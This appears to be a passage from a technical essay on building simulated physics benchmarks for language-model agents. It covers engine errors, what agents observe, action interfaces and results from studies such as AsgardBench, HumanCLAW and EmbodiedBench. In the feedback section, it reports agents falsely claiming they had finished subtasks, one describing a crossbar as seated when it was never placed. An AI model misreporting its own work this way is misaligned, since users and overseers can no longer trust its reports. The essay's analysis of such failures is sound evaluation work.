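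Physics simulators can drop contacts between objects in crowded rooms. Isaac Sim's Newton option reserves space for 200 contacts by default and ignores any beyond that, which makes the results wrong. At four contacts per box, 50 boxes on a floor would reach that limit. PhysX can also drop contacts without stopping when it runs on a graphics processor, and NVIDIA advises treating the resulting warnings as hard failures.

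MuJoCo resets the simulation and raises a warning if positions, velocities or accelerations become invalid or unreasonably large. An agent halfway through a puzzle could lose all its progress and have no way of knowing why. The harness should then stop the episode and run it again, since counting it as a failure would blame the agent for the engine's error.

Engines have ordinary bugs too. Isaac Sim 6.2 fixed a bug that could make Newton lose part of a time step when the builder had divided each step into an even number of smaller ones. A drop test would catch this, because an object should take 0.45 seconds to fall one metre but would take twice as long if half of every step were lost.

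### Realism, speed and repeatability

More steps per second generally make contacts more accurate, but the amount of computation rises in proportion. The examples in NVIDIA's documentation range from 60 to 1,000 steps per second, or 3,600 to 60,000 steps for a one-minute episode. Speed matters a great deal when developers train a robot policy in thousands of rooms at once, but less when a language model chooses the actions, because the model may take several seconds over each one. According to MuJoCo's manual, modern computers can already simulate most robots in real time, so developers testing language models can usually use the shorter steps.

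Tuning the physics takes up the builder's time. In *Pick and place in Space/Zero gravity (0g)*, a user asks whether to keep adjusting friction or attach the object to the gripper when it closes. The reply is that friction grasping is rarely worth the effort for someone who doesn't care much about contact physics. That seems right for a puzzle about levers or balance. Liquids and cloth add further work, and NVIDIA's *Newton Backend* still describes the Newton engine's solver for cloth and soft bodies as experimental.

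A builder who changes the physics settings later may also change the puzzles. In *Any Guidance for More Realistic Isaac Simulation?*, a user found that changing the number of simulation steps per second noticeably altered how objects behaved. Switching engines is riskier. NVIDIA warns that objects tuned for PhysX may need new settings in Newton, and that Newton can't simulate joints that form a closed loop, such as those in a folding gate. Scores from before and after either change aren't comparable until the builder reruns the scripted solutions.

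An episode may not repeat exactly even with the same seed and settings. MuJoCo guarantees identical results only for the same version on the same type of machine, and even tiny numerical differences grow quickly once objects touch. PhysX also requires the builder to add the objects in the same order. By default, adding a lamp on the far side of the room can change where a box comes to rest, even if the two never touch. An optional setting prevents this but slows the simulation somewhat.

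Builders should therefore record the engine version, the hardware and the order of the objects along with the seed. They can also run each scripted solution many times, moving the objects by a millimetre or so each time. If the script sometimes fails, the puzzle is too sensitive, and some of an agent's passes and failures will be due to luck. The tall box would have this problem if the agent had to choose between pushing at 0.49 m and 0.51 m. Using heights of 0.3 m and 0.8 m would test the same prediction without letting small errors in the engine change the answer.

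## Choosing what the agent is shown

The benchmark's builder decides how much of the simulator's record of the room the agent receives. An agent that receives the distance to a key doesn't have to judge it by eye, and one that receives a list of everything it has tried doesn't have to remember it. This information usually makes a task easier, but the task then no longer tests the ability that the information replaces. That can be a fault or a useful simplification, depending on which abilities the builder wants to measure.

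### One scene, three descriptions

Take the tall box with the key behind it, which slides aside if the agent pushes it low but tips onto the key if the agent pushes it high. The builder could present this scene in at least three ways:

| What the agent receives | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|
| A raw image of the box, with one end of the key visible behind it | What the objects are, how wide and how far away the box is, how much friction the floor has, and where to push |
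| The same image, with outlines labelled "box" and "key" | The width, the distance, the friction and where to push |
| A text list: "Box, 0.4 m wide, 1.2 m tall, 10 kg, friction 0.4, 1.5 m ahead. Key, on the floor behind the box." | Where to push |

With the text list, the agent could pass by putting the numbers into the formula for sliding and tipping. With the raw image, it has to estimate the width by eye, and it may need a trial push to learn anything about the friction. A robot in a real room would face much the same problem. But a failure with the raw image is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have noticed the key.

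The labelled image makes that explanation unlikely and keeps the simulated physics. But the agent no longer has to search for a key if its few visible pixels are labelled, or if a text list includes objects the camera can't see.

### Camera position, resolution and timing

A ceiling camera shows the whole room at once, which removes most of the searching and remembering that a camera on the agent's own body requires. Several cameras also make it easier to judge distances and see behind objects.

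Resolution determines what the agent can recognise from afar. A camera with a 90-degree field of view covers an area 6 m wide at a distance of 3 m. A 6 cm key takes up 1% of that width, which is about 10 pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide but fewer than three in an image 256 pixels wide. With the smaller image, the agent has to walk closer to recognise the key, which is reasonable in a test of searching. A builder who wants to test physical prediction should use the sharper image and check that people can recognise everything in it.

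Sharp images don't help an agent distinguish two states that look the same. Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *AsgardBench*, which uses the household simulator AI2-THOR. Sliced bread looked almost identical to a whole loaf, so they moved the slices slightly apart. They also removed the pepper shaker because it looked too much like the salt shaker. These changes make objects easier to recognize without making meals easier to plan.

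An agent that receives one image after each script of movements, as models did in the Animal-AI arena, can miss events between images, such as an object moving by itself. A ball rolling at 2 m/s crosses a one-metre gap in half a second. The agent needs at least two images of the ball in the gap to work out its speed and direction, and the camera has to take four images a second to guarantee that. With those images, the agent doesn't have to infer from the final scene where the ball went.

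### ESI-Bench: finding the evidence

ESI-Bench has 3,081 questions in 10 categories and 29 subcategories. Examples include whether two objects are touching, what is under a sweater and which container holds more water. The agent gathers evidence by walking around and handling objects in OmniGibson, and gives a confidence level with its answer. Its prompt contains the current image and a record of its actions, with brief summaries of what it saw. Hong and colleagues found that models came up with several ways to check whether a chestnut was inside a glass, including looking from above and trying to pour it out.

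The table gives the percentage of correct answers in three subcategories for Hong and colleagues' comparison between ready-made views and control of the body.

| | GPT-5, one fixed view | GPT-5, in control | GPT-5, ideal views | People, one fixed view | People, in control | People, ideal views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object inside the glass? | 30 | 66 | 96 | 41 | 94 | 97 |
| Are the objects touching? | 40 | 64 | 90 | 36 | 88 | 91 |
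| What shape do the objects form? | 25 | 26 | 26 | 32 | 74 | 86 |

With one fixed view, people did only somewhat better than GPT-5 on the glasses and slightly worse on contact, but they did much better than GPT-5 when they could choose where to look. Clearly different viewpoints appeared in 72% of people's recorded paths, compared with 39% of GPT-5's. After seeing more, people changed their answer in 41% of cases and GPT-5 in 16%. Hong and colleagues conclude that models settle on an answer too early. The viewpoint figures support this better than the revision figures do, since an agent whose first answer is right has no reason to change it. GPT-5 is also well behind current models.

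GPT-5 scored 26% on the shape questions even with the ideal views. These questions ask, for instance, whether three cups form an equilateral triangle. Choosing views was therefore not its main problem, and it apparently couldn't judge the distances from the images.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why 30 random views helped so little. The views may miss the one useful angle, bury it among irrelevant images, or seem to contradict each other when objects are half hidden. The researchers did not test these explanations separately.

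### Depth and 3D reconstructions

A depth image records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Software can also build a 3D model of the room from several ordinary images. Hong and colleagues used one such program, VGGT, and turned its output into a description of the objects and their positions for Gemini 3.1. In another version, they took error-free positions directly from the simulator.

When it controlled the body, Gemini answered 57% of questions correctly using plain images, 52% using VGGT's reconstruction and 68% using the true positions. The differences were larger on the shape questions, where Gemini scored 28% from a single view with the plain image, 10% with the reconstruction and 71% with the true positions. Hong and colleagues inspected the failures and found that VGGT most often turned one partly visible object into several. It also added objects that weren't there and misplaced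 real ones. They suspect that the language model treats the description as reliable, so it can reason correctly and still get the wrong answer.

The reconstruction did help on questions about objects that look like something else from certain angles, raising Gemini's score from 68% to 76%. One of Hong and colleagues' examples of harm is also weak. From a single view, the score for counting partly hidden objects fell from 3.3% to 0%, which is probably a difference of one question. When Gemini controlled the body, it scored slightly higher on the same task with the reconstruction than with plain images.

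An agent given true positions can answer a question about a triangle with arithmetic. True positions didn't help with questions about stacking, though. When Gemini controlled the body, it scored 79% on these with images and about 69% with true positions. The description may leave out details of shape that determine whether one object will rest on another.

*RoboARCade* (Sharma, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of showing depth to agents that control robot arms in 22 simulated tasks. In the plain version, agents received colour and depth images from several cameras. In the richer version, they could look around a 3D model of the scene and try out a position with a virtual gripper before moving the robot. The richer version raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 48.3% to 49.8% at 2.3 times the cost, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 36.8% to 43.6% at 1.7 times the cost. The virtual gripper also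 changed how agents gave commands, so better vision may not explain the whole gain.

Sharma and colleagues classed only 2% to 6% of the subtasks that agents attempted as failures of visual understanding. That category covers agents that misunderstand what to do in the scene. An agent that understands the scene but misjudges a peg's position by a few millimetres would count as lacking precision instead, so the low figure is not evidence that these models judge distances well.

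### AsgardBench: changing the plan

AsgardBench tests whether an agent changes its plan when it sees something unexpected. It has 108 household tasks of 12 types. A "find" command places the agent in front of the object it names, so the agent doesn't have to search or navigate. In one task the agent has to drink coffee from a mug, then wash the mug and put it away. If the mug turns out to be dirty, the agent has to wash it before drinking, and if the sink is full, it has to clear the sink before washing the mug.

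The prompt contains two images, taken before and after the last action. It also includes the names of about 40 kinds of object in the room, but not their positions or whether they are clean. The rest consists of household rules, a list of past actions marked as successes or failures, and the model's notes and previous plan. The model writes a new plan for the whole remaining task, and the harness carries out only the first action.

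Tupini and colleagues removed or added parts of this prompt. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. A dash means they didn't test that combination.

| | Usual prompt | No success or failure reports | Reasons for failures added | No images | No images, reasons added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5 | – | – | 36.1 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5 | – | – | 35.2 | – |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8 | 55.2 | 66.4 | 21.9 | 41.4 |
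| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4 | 26.9 | 35.2 | 13.9 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4o | 23.4 | 21.3 | 41.2 | 4.2 | 8.6 |

All five models lost more than half their score without images, though Claude Opus 4.5 still completed over a third of the tasks blind. The prompt gives a blind agent some help. If the agent can't put toast on a plate, for example, it can guess that the plate is dirty, and the rules explain how to wash it. It could also wash every dish as a precaution, if it stayed within the step limit.

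Written explanations of why an action failed, such as that a mug must be in the sink before the agent can clean it, can replace much of what the images provide. Qwen3-VL did better with these explanations and no images than with images and plain success or failure reports.

Tupini and colleagues overstate two of their results. They say detailed reasons helped every model, but Kimi-K2.5 scored slightly lower with them. They also say models did worse without the image from before the last action, but four of the eight models they tested this way did better, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. One task is worth about 0.9 percentage points and scores vary between runs, so most of these differences are too small to interpret.

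### Why a test of perception has to fail without images

If an agent scores as well without images as with them, its score doesn't measure how well it interprets images, even if it uses them when they are provided. This can happen because text in the prompt carries the same information, or because one routine works whatever the room looks like. Tupini and colleagues cite EmbodiedBench, a suite of household, navigation and manipulation tasks, as a benchmark where text-only agents can do about as well as agents given images.

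One way to check whether agents use the images is to run the same agents without them. Hong and colleagues went further and gave a model only the question, with no list of objects or record of actions. It answered 37% correctly, because many questions have few possible answers. Gemini scored 43% with one fixed view and 57% when it controlled the body, so the images and actions helped on average.

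Counting was an exception. The model that saw only the question got 24% right, while Gemini got 23% when it had to find its own views. Hong and colleagues write that exploring still beat guessing from the wording here, but their figures contradict this. The counting tasks do depend on images, since Gemini did far better when it was given the ideal views.

If an agent fails a task without images, that shows only that the task requires sight. For example, an agent has to see that a mug is dirty to know that it needs washing, but it doesn't have to predict how anything will move. A benchmark meant to test physical understanding needs images that show something that affects the physical outcome, such as which of two boxes is wide enough to slide without tipping.

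### Feedback, the agent's body and memory

With feedback on its last action, the agent doesn't have to notice for itself what happened. In the key-and-door room, a message such as "the box moved 30 cm and hit the table leg" would save it from comparing two images. Some feedback is still fair, because the result of an action can be hard to see. A toaster in AI2-THOR looks nearly the same on and off, so without feedback the agent might be unable to tell whether its command had worked.

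If agents are told when a subtask is finished, the benchmark no longer tests a more important ability, which is judging this for themselves. Sharma and colleagues left that judgment to the agents, which wrongly claimed success on between 24% and 39% of the subtasks they attempted. In one case, GPT-6 Astra described a crossbar as seated and stable when it had never been placed. Confirmation messages would have prevented many of these errors, but they would also have hidden a weakness that would matter in a real workshop.

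Agents also need information about their own bodies. In AI2-THOR, a held object floats at the bottom of the image and can look as if it is resting on a counter, so Tupini and colleagues drew a translucent hand over it. The hand gives agents information that people get from touch. All six models they tested without the hand did worse, with GLM-4.6V falling from 30.6% to 15.7%.

Giving the agent a history makes long tasks easier and leaves it less to remember. Designers can include every image, a list of actions, or notes written by the model. In AsgardBench, removing the notes lowered Kimi-K2.5's score from 68.8% to 61.1% but raised GPT-4o's from 23.4% to 29.9%. A weaker model may record something false, such as that a dirty plate is clean, and then keep acting on it.

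### RoboColiseum: removing one input at a time

RoboColiseum is a platform for testing robot control in simulation, and its protocol keeps the test layouts hidden (*RoboColiseum*, 2026). In October 2026, its organisers published tests of four multimodal models. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that supplies camera images, the measured positions of the robot's joints and gripper, and depth readings with realistic noise. The harness also gives the distance by which each movement missed its target and keeps a recent history. In tests with GPT-6 Astra, they removed some of these inputs one at a time.

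| Removed | Successes | Average planning decisions | Average robot steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 119 |
| Reports of how far movements missed | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146 |
| Depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158 |
| Gripper dimensions and contact advice | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 187 |
| Nothing (block-in-box task) | 4 of 4 | 27.5 | 229 |
| History (block-in-box task) | 2 of 4 | 66.5 | 355 |

The success rates are very weak evidence. Astra attempted each of the ten tasks once per version, so the fall from 90% to 80% without depth is a difference of one task. The history comparison used only four layouts of one task, with one attempt at each. Astra took more decisions and steps in every row, but one or two runs that got stuck could account for much of an average.

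The layout times in the history test show this. Without history, the two failed attempts took 208 and 199 minutes, up from 84 and 47 with it. The times for the other two attempts changed much less, and one was faster. In both failures, Astra picked up the block and then kept repeating the same attempts to place it. An agent with no record of its attempts could easily repeat them, so the explanation is plausible, though the sample is tiny.

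In the feedback test, Huang and colleagues removed the summaries that compared each requested movement with the actual one, but left the robot's measured position and the history in the prompt. Astra could still have worked out the error from these, so the test measured the value of being given the comparison rather than the value of feedback as a whole. The gripper test removed advice on making contact along with the gripper's dimensions, so Astra also lost some help with physical reasoning.

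Depth seemed to matter more on a real robot, where Astra folded a towel only after Huang and colleagues added a depth sensor. They also changed some of the instructions, according to a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), so the sensor may not be the only reason Astra succeeded.

Huang and colleagues also tested all four models with poorer images that combined lost frames, blocked lenses and visual noise. The table compares the models' scores, from 0 to 1, on the same instruction-following tasks with these images and under normal conditions. The last two columns give their scores after the camera was moved and after the instructions were reworded.

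| | Normal | Poor images | Moved camera | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Rewording the instructions without changing the images lowered every model's score by between 0.09 and 0.18. Opus's score fell only slightly more than that with poor images, which is little evidence that it has trouble interpreting them. Sol's score fell by 0.77, which is much too large a drop to attribute to a general sensitivity to changed inputs. Sol might have failed to recognise objects through the noise, or acted as though nothing were wrong when frames were missing. To find out, a benchmark designer could test lost frames, blocked lenses and noise separately, and let the agent ask for another picture before it moves.

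## Choosing what the agent can do

An agent's commands determine which decisions it can make. If the command is "push the box", the agent can't choose how high to push, and the tall-box puzzle depends on that choice. An agent that has to set the force of every motor in an arm makes that choice along with thousands of others, and may well fail before the arm reaches the box.

### Five ways to put a cup on a shelf

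The table compares five action interfaces for an agent that controls a robot arm and has to put a cup on a shelf.

| Interface | Typical command | What the model decides | What the software handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint commands | Set the force of each of seven motors, many times a second | The arm's whole movement, its speed and its grip | Applying the forces |
| Short motions | "Move the hand 2 cm up" | Where the hand goes next, and when to close or open it | Turning the joints so that the hand moves as asked |
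| Named skills | "Pick up the cup", "put it on the shelf" | Which objects to use, and in what order | The route, the grip, the arm's path and the cup's resting place |
| Calls to a trained robot policy | "Put the cup on the shelf", with a limit of 250 steps | What to ask for, and when to ask again | Every movement, which the policy chooses from camera images |
| Programs | Code that finds the cup, moves the hand there and tries again if the hand is empty | The procedure, including what to do if something goes wrong | Whatever the available functions do |

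Where programs fall in this order depends on their functions, which can be anything from "pick up" to the joint controls that agents used in Embodied Playground.

The main physical judgment in this task is where to let go of the cup. A cup with an 8 cm wide base and centered weight stays up only if more than 4 cm of the base is on the shelf. With the skill "put it on the shelf", the software picks a safe spot, so a model can pass even if it can't predict whether the cup will balance. With 2 cm motions, the model has to determine from the image when the cup is far enough in. Joint commands require this too, but the arm may knock the cup over long before the model has to decide where to release it.

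### EmbodiedBench: skills and short motions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, set 1,128 tasks in four environments. Two of the environments use named skills:

- EB-ALFRED has 300 household tasks in AI2-THOR. The agent chooses from between 171 and 298 commands, such as "find an apple".
- EB-Habitat has 300 tasks that involve rearranging a home with 70 skills. The agent can go directly to furniture but not to small objects, so it has to search.

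The other two use short motions:

- EB-Navigation has 300 tasks in which the agent reaches an object by moving and turning in fixed amounts.
- EB-Manipulation has 228 tasks for a robot arm. Each command consists of seven numbers that set the hand's position and angle and open or close the gripper. The harness also draws numbered boxes around objects and supplies their estimated positions.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, including results for two models without images.

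| | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in early 2025 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4o without images | 58.0 | 56.0 | 17.4 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0 | 32.7 | 32.8 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini without images | 31.3 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models do well on high-level tasks but struggle with low-level manipulation. But GPT-4o did about as well at steering through rooms with short motions as at household tasks with skills, so the scores don't show a general gap between the two kinds of action. The environments also differ in their tasks and step limits, so the action interface is only one possible reason the arm tasks were harder.

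Removing the images barely affected GPT-4o on the household tasks, and GPT-4o-mini did better without them. The action "find an apple" works whether or not the agent can see an apple. The agent also receives text feedback on whether each action worked and sometimes why it failed. When Yang and colleagues removed this feedback, GPT-4o's success rate on the 50 basic EB-ALFRED tasks fell by 10 percentage points. These tasks therefore depend mostly on knowing household procedures and reading the feedback.

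Without images, GPT-4o lost about 70% of its score in EB-Navigation. It lost only 44% in EB-Manipulation, probably because the text still contained the objects' estimated positions. Yang and colleagues say that removing images lowers scores on low-level tasks by 40% to 70%. That is true of GPT-4o, but GPT-4o-mini's score in EB-Manipulation rose slightly.

Current agents score much higher in at least three of the environments. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026), which tested models with and without extra tools, reports best scores of 92% on EB-ALFRED, 77% on EB-Habitat and 85% on EB-Navigation. On EB-Manipulation, the tools added only 7 percentage points on average. They helped more on three real-robot tasks, one of which involved a balance scale. Every model failed all ten attempts at each task without tools, while the best agents succeeded eight or nine times with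 them.

### NativeEmbodied: adding the steering back

Keeping the kind of task the same and changing the commands gives a cleaner measure of an interface's effect. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with NativeEmbodied, a set of 1,085 tasks in AI2-THOR. Agents can move any distance and turn by any angle. Some tasks involve putting an object in a given place. In one version of these tasks, the agent has ready-made navigation commands, and in the other it has to control each move and turn itself.

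| | With navigation commands | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 34% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 22% |

All four models did much worse when they had to steer, even though they had 30 steps instead of 20. They could evidently plan many tasks that they couldn't complete.

Aiming was even harder. In the search tasks, the agent has to find an object, approach it and line it up with a crosshair in the centre of the image. The best model, o3, succeeded in 35% of them, and Claude 4 Sonnet never succeeded. On average, o3's closest aim was 33 pixels (roughly seven degrees) from the object, and GPT-4o's was 131 pixels away.

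Peng and colleagues then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet one missing skill at a time. A "LookAt" command, which aims the camera at any visible object, greatly improved its searching. Giving it an accurate text description of each image made little difference, so recognising objects was probably not the main problem. All these models are old, but the method would work just as well with new ones.

Peng and colleagues call their commands "native" because they resemble a robot's basic movements. The commands are still simplified, since a single one picks up an object and the agent doesn't control legs or fingers.

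### HumanCLAW: removing balance and motor errors

*HumanCLAW* has the model control a simulated human body with a camera at eye level. A person's pose has more than a hundred moving parts, far too many for a language model to set several times a second, so the model chooses one skill every half second of simulated time, such as walking a given distance, turning by a given angle or sitting at a given height. There is no command for "sit on the sofa", so the model has to find the sofa, approach it, turn around and decide when to sit.

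A separate program, trained on recordings of human movement, turns each command into half a second of full-body motion. In tests, the body walked 97% of the requested distance and turned 99% of the requested angle. On stairs, it covered only 74% to 79% of the requested height, but the shortfall was consistent.

The simulator then applies what HumanCLAW calls half-physics. Walls block the body, and its limbs can knock over furniture, but the simulator moves the body at set speeds instead of calculating the forces in its joints. The body can't lose its balance, so a failed episode is unlikely to be due to a fall.

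The benchmark has 1,218 episodes in 41 simulated houses, and it scores three stages:

1. **Find:** the target appears in the image and the model reports seeing it.
2. **Navigate:** the body comes within 20 cm of the target and the model decides to stop.
3. **Interact:** the body is sitting on the target when the model stops.

Only the 597 episodes whose target is a bed, couch or toilet count towards the third stage. The other 621 end after navigation. The table gives success rates for the five best of the nine models.

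| | Find | Navigate | Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |

The other four models were on the target in at most 0.2% of episodes. The strict 20 cm limit explains only part of the failure to navigate. With a limit of one metre, Gemini 3.1 would have scored 52.5% and GPT-5.5 15.5%. Stopping at the right time was a bigger problem for GPT-5.5, which came within 20 cm of the target twice as often as it was credited with reaching it.

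HumanCLAW's makers used fixed rules to assign one cause to each failure, combining the results of all nine models.

| Stage | What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target the model had found (3,706 failures) | Stopped too far away | 30% |
| | Arrived but didn't stop | 20% |
| | Lost sight of the target or found it too late | 17% |
| | Kept walking against an obstacle | 14% |
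| | Moved freely but never closed in on the target | 10% |
| | Reported seeing a target that was out of view | 9% |
| Sitting after reaching the seat (513 failures) | Sat where there was no seat | 58% |
| | Never tried to sit | 19% |
| | Sat on the wrong thing | 14% |
| | Sat on the seat, then moved off it | 9% |

HumanCLAW concludes from this that models recognise objects well but lose track of their own bodies. The breakdown supports that description but doesn't establish the cause, because the model has no sense of touch and receives no report of its body's position. A person backing up to a sofa can feel it against their legs, but the model has to turn its camera away from the sofa before sitting and then rely on memory. HumanCLAW acknowledges that a contact signal may be what's missing. Repeating the episodes with the added message "your legs are touching something" could test this.

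The harness also has a large effect on the scores. Before the body moves, a second call to the model checks certain commands against the current image and can replace them. In a test of 100 episodes with Gemma, removing this check reduced successful navigation from 27% to 2%. The low scores therefore apply to these models with this harness, and stronger models are now available.

### Anthropic's robotics study

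*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which Anthropic gave its own and other companies' models several ways to control the same robots. The models could set motor forces or arm movements directly, write a controller in Python, direct a trained policy, or train a policy of their own. The researchers paused the simulation of the legged robots while the models chose their actions, so slow replies didn't cause falls.

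Models that directly controlled a simulated arm on 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, had success rates from 0% to 5.5%. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in 11 of 200 attempts. Models often reached or touched the right object before failing, and newer ones tended to get further.

Berman and colleagues then added a cursor to the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move it to any point and get back what was there and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32% of 50 attempts. Depth images and coloured outlines of objects made little difference, although they contain similar information. Much of the original failure therefore seems to have come from trouble locating objects precisely, rather than trouble predicting what would happen to them.

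In another version, MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model, proposed each arm movement, and the tested models could accept, change or replace it. All of them did far better than when they controlled the arm directly, but worse than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview did worse than some older models because it rejected too many good proposals.

Three new tasks showed the language model's contribution more clearly, because MolmoAct couldn't complete any of them by itself. Several models had a few successes, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Older Claude models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, while newer ones followed them much less. Recognising that a proposed movement will fail requires predicting its result, so it is better evidence of physical understanding than a high score with a reliable policy. The sample is small, with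 36 attempts per model.

Results also depended on the robot's body. No model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, but several wrote programs that kept a four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 on a set of navigation tasks when given a trained walking policy. Giving the models the robot's heading in degrees helped in every configuration tested, which fits HumanCLAW's finding that models lose track of their position.

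Even the ranking of models depended on the interface. In a new pinball-like game, GPT-5.4 did relatively poorly when it moved the flippers itself or wrote a controller, but it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

### The same tasks at different levels

Newer models still do poorly when they have to estimate hand positions from images. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared several interfaces on 16 tasks that require a robot arm and memory of earlier events. Each result for Gemini 3.8 Flash covers 800 episodes.

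| What the model supplied | Success |
|---|---|
| Hand positions, one small movement after another | 13.1% |
| Key hand positions, with software planning the path between them | 17.3% |
| Spoken-style goals for a trained policy | 34.0% |
| The same, with a target point marked on the image | 51.9% |
| Nothing (a related policy worked alone) | 46.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reached 30.0% with key positions when it used more reasoning, still well below the 53.9% it reached with goals and marked targets. Lai and colleagues conclude that models understand what to do but not how to move.

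Replacing Gemini's goals and target points with correct ones from the simulator raised success from 51.9% to 83.1%. The policy still failed in about 17% of episodes with ideal instructions, and Gemini's instructions account for roughly another 31 percentage points of failure. Without this comparison, a builder couldn't tell how much the model and the policy each contributed to the original score.

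Results from agents that write programs complicate Lai and colleagues' conclusion. On tasks with moved objects or changed goals, a trained policy succeeded in 28.4% of episodes. Opus 5.5 reached 56.9% by writing programs that used detectors and depth cameras to locate objects, then moved the hand to them. Giving Opus access to the trained policy lowered its score to 48.4%, but the same access raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's score from 10.6% to 36.2%. Opus could specify successful movements once software had measured the objects' positions, much as Mythos Preview did better with the cursor.

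Short motions worked well on real robots in *Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro chose steps such as moving the hand 2 or 4 cm in a named direction, and usually saw the result of each step before choosing the next. It succeeded in 89 of 100 attempts to put objects on a plate or in a bowl. Two systems that wrote programs succeeded in 44 and 57. Two trained policies succeeded in 39 and 35, although the team had fine-tuned them on only 164 demonstrations.

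These tasks were simple, and the harness helped a lot. It reported the hand's height and whether the hand was touching anything, and it automatically restarted failed grasps. Removing the restart lowered success on the five tasks with a plate from 96% to 72%. The study shows that direct control need not fail almost every time, but it doesn't show that small steps alone would solve the harder tasks in the other benchmarks.

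Step size limits precision, as it did for turns in the Animal-AI arena. When Chen and colleagues reduced the step from 2 cm to 1 cm for stacking blocks and inserting pegs, Gemini's success rate rose from 60% to 82%. Smaller steps also use up the budget faster, so with fine steps throughout, the agent was precise but often ran out of time.

The commands also need clear definitions. When Chen and colleagues replaced the six movement commands with arbitrary symbols but explained each one, Gemini did nearly as well as before. Without the explanations, it had to learn what each symbol did by trying it and comparing the images before and after. It succeeded in 1 of 20 episodes and identified 23% of the symbols correctly, compared with 17% expected from guessing. A benchmark that leaves a command's direction or distance unclear may end up testing whether the agent can work out the controls.

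### What success and failure reveal

Peng and colleagues object to high-level commands because they skip aiming and navigation, which a real robot has to do. HumanCLAW raises the opposite concern about full motor control. If a humanoid falls on the stairs, the fall doesn't show whether the model was right to climb them. The first objection therefore applies most strongly to successes and the second to failures.

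| | If the agent succeeds | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named skills or a trained policy | It chose suitable objects and goals, but the software may have made all the physical decisions | It probably made a poor choice, provided that the skills work and the agent could see what it needed |
| Joint commands or short motions | It combined seeing, deciding and moving well enough to get the physical result | The cause could be any of these, including poor aim |

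The most informative results are therefore failures with reliable skills and successes with direct control. Even then, an agent using short motions might succeed by nudging an object until it looks right, without predicting anything. A failure with named skills is evidence about physical understanding only if the commands leave the agent a physical decision to make. HumanCLAW similarly notes that, in its own results, what counts as a bad decision depends on how much each skill includes.

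The right interface also depends on the purpose of the test. Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model without a good controller understates what it could do in a real robot. Tests of a deployed system's risks should therefore include the best available tools, while tests of physical understanding should exclude any tool that makes the decision being tested.

For the tall box with a key behind it, the puzzle tests whether the agent can decide how high on the box to push. The agent could be given the command "push the box at height *h*", and the software would handle the approach and the slow push. The agent would then have to choose the height itself, but couldn't fail through clumsy steering. The builder could add one version in which the agent also steers the hand, and another in which it steers the hand to a height that the harness supplies.

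Here are two possible sets of results, with invented numbers:

| | Agent chooses the height | Agent steers to a supplied height | Agent does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 90% | 35% | 31% |
| Second agent | 40% | 80% | 32% |

The two agents look equally capable when they have to both choose a height and steer. The first usually chooses a suitable height but steers badly, while the second steers well but chooses heights no better than chance. If the box is 1.2 m tall and slides only when pushed below 0.5 m, a height chosen at random would be suitable about 42% of the time.

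## Setting time, budget and practice

An agent that picks the right height for a push still fails if the episode ends before it pushes. The benchmark's designers affect whether this happens when they set whether the room keeps moving while the model thinks, how many steps or minutes the agent gets, whether it can practise first, and who decides that the task is finished.

### A rolling ball and a slow model

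Suppose a ball rolls across the floor at a steady 0.5 m/s, and the agent has to block it with a plank before it goes under a cabinet 3 m away. The model takes 20 seconds to answer, and the arm then takes 2 seconds to put the plank down.

If the simulator pauses during the model call, the ball is still where the image showed it when the arm starts to move. It rolls 1 m during the movement, so the agent has to place the plank at least 1 m ahead of it. If the simulator keeps running, the call lasts long enough for the ball to roll 10 m. The ball goes under the cabinet after six seconds, before the answer arrives, so the agent fails however well it understands rolling.

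With a ball speed $v$, a model delay $\tau$ and a movement time $m$, the plank has to land at least

$$d = v(\tau + m)$$

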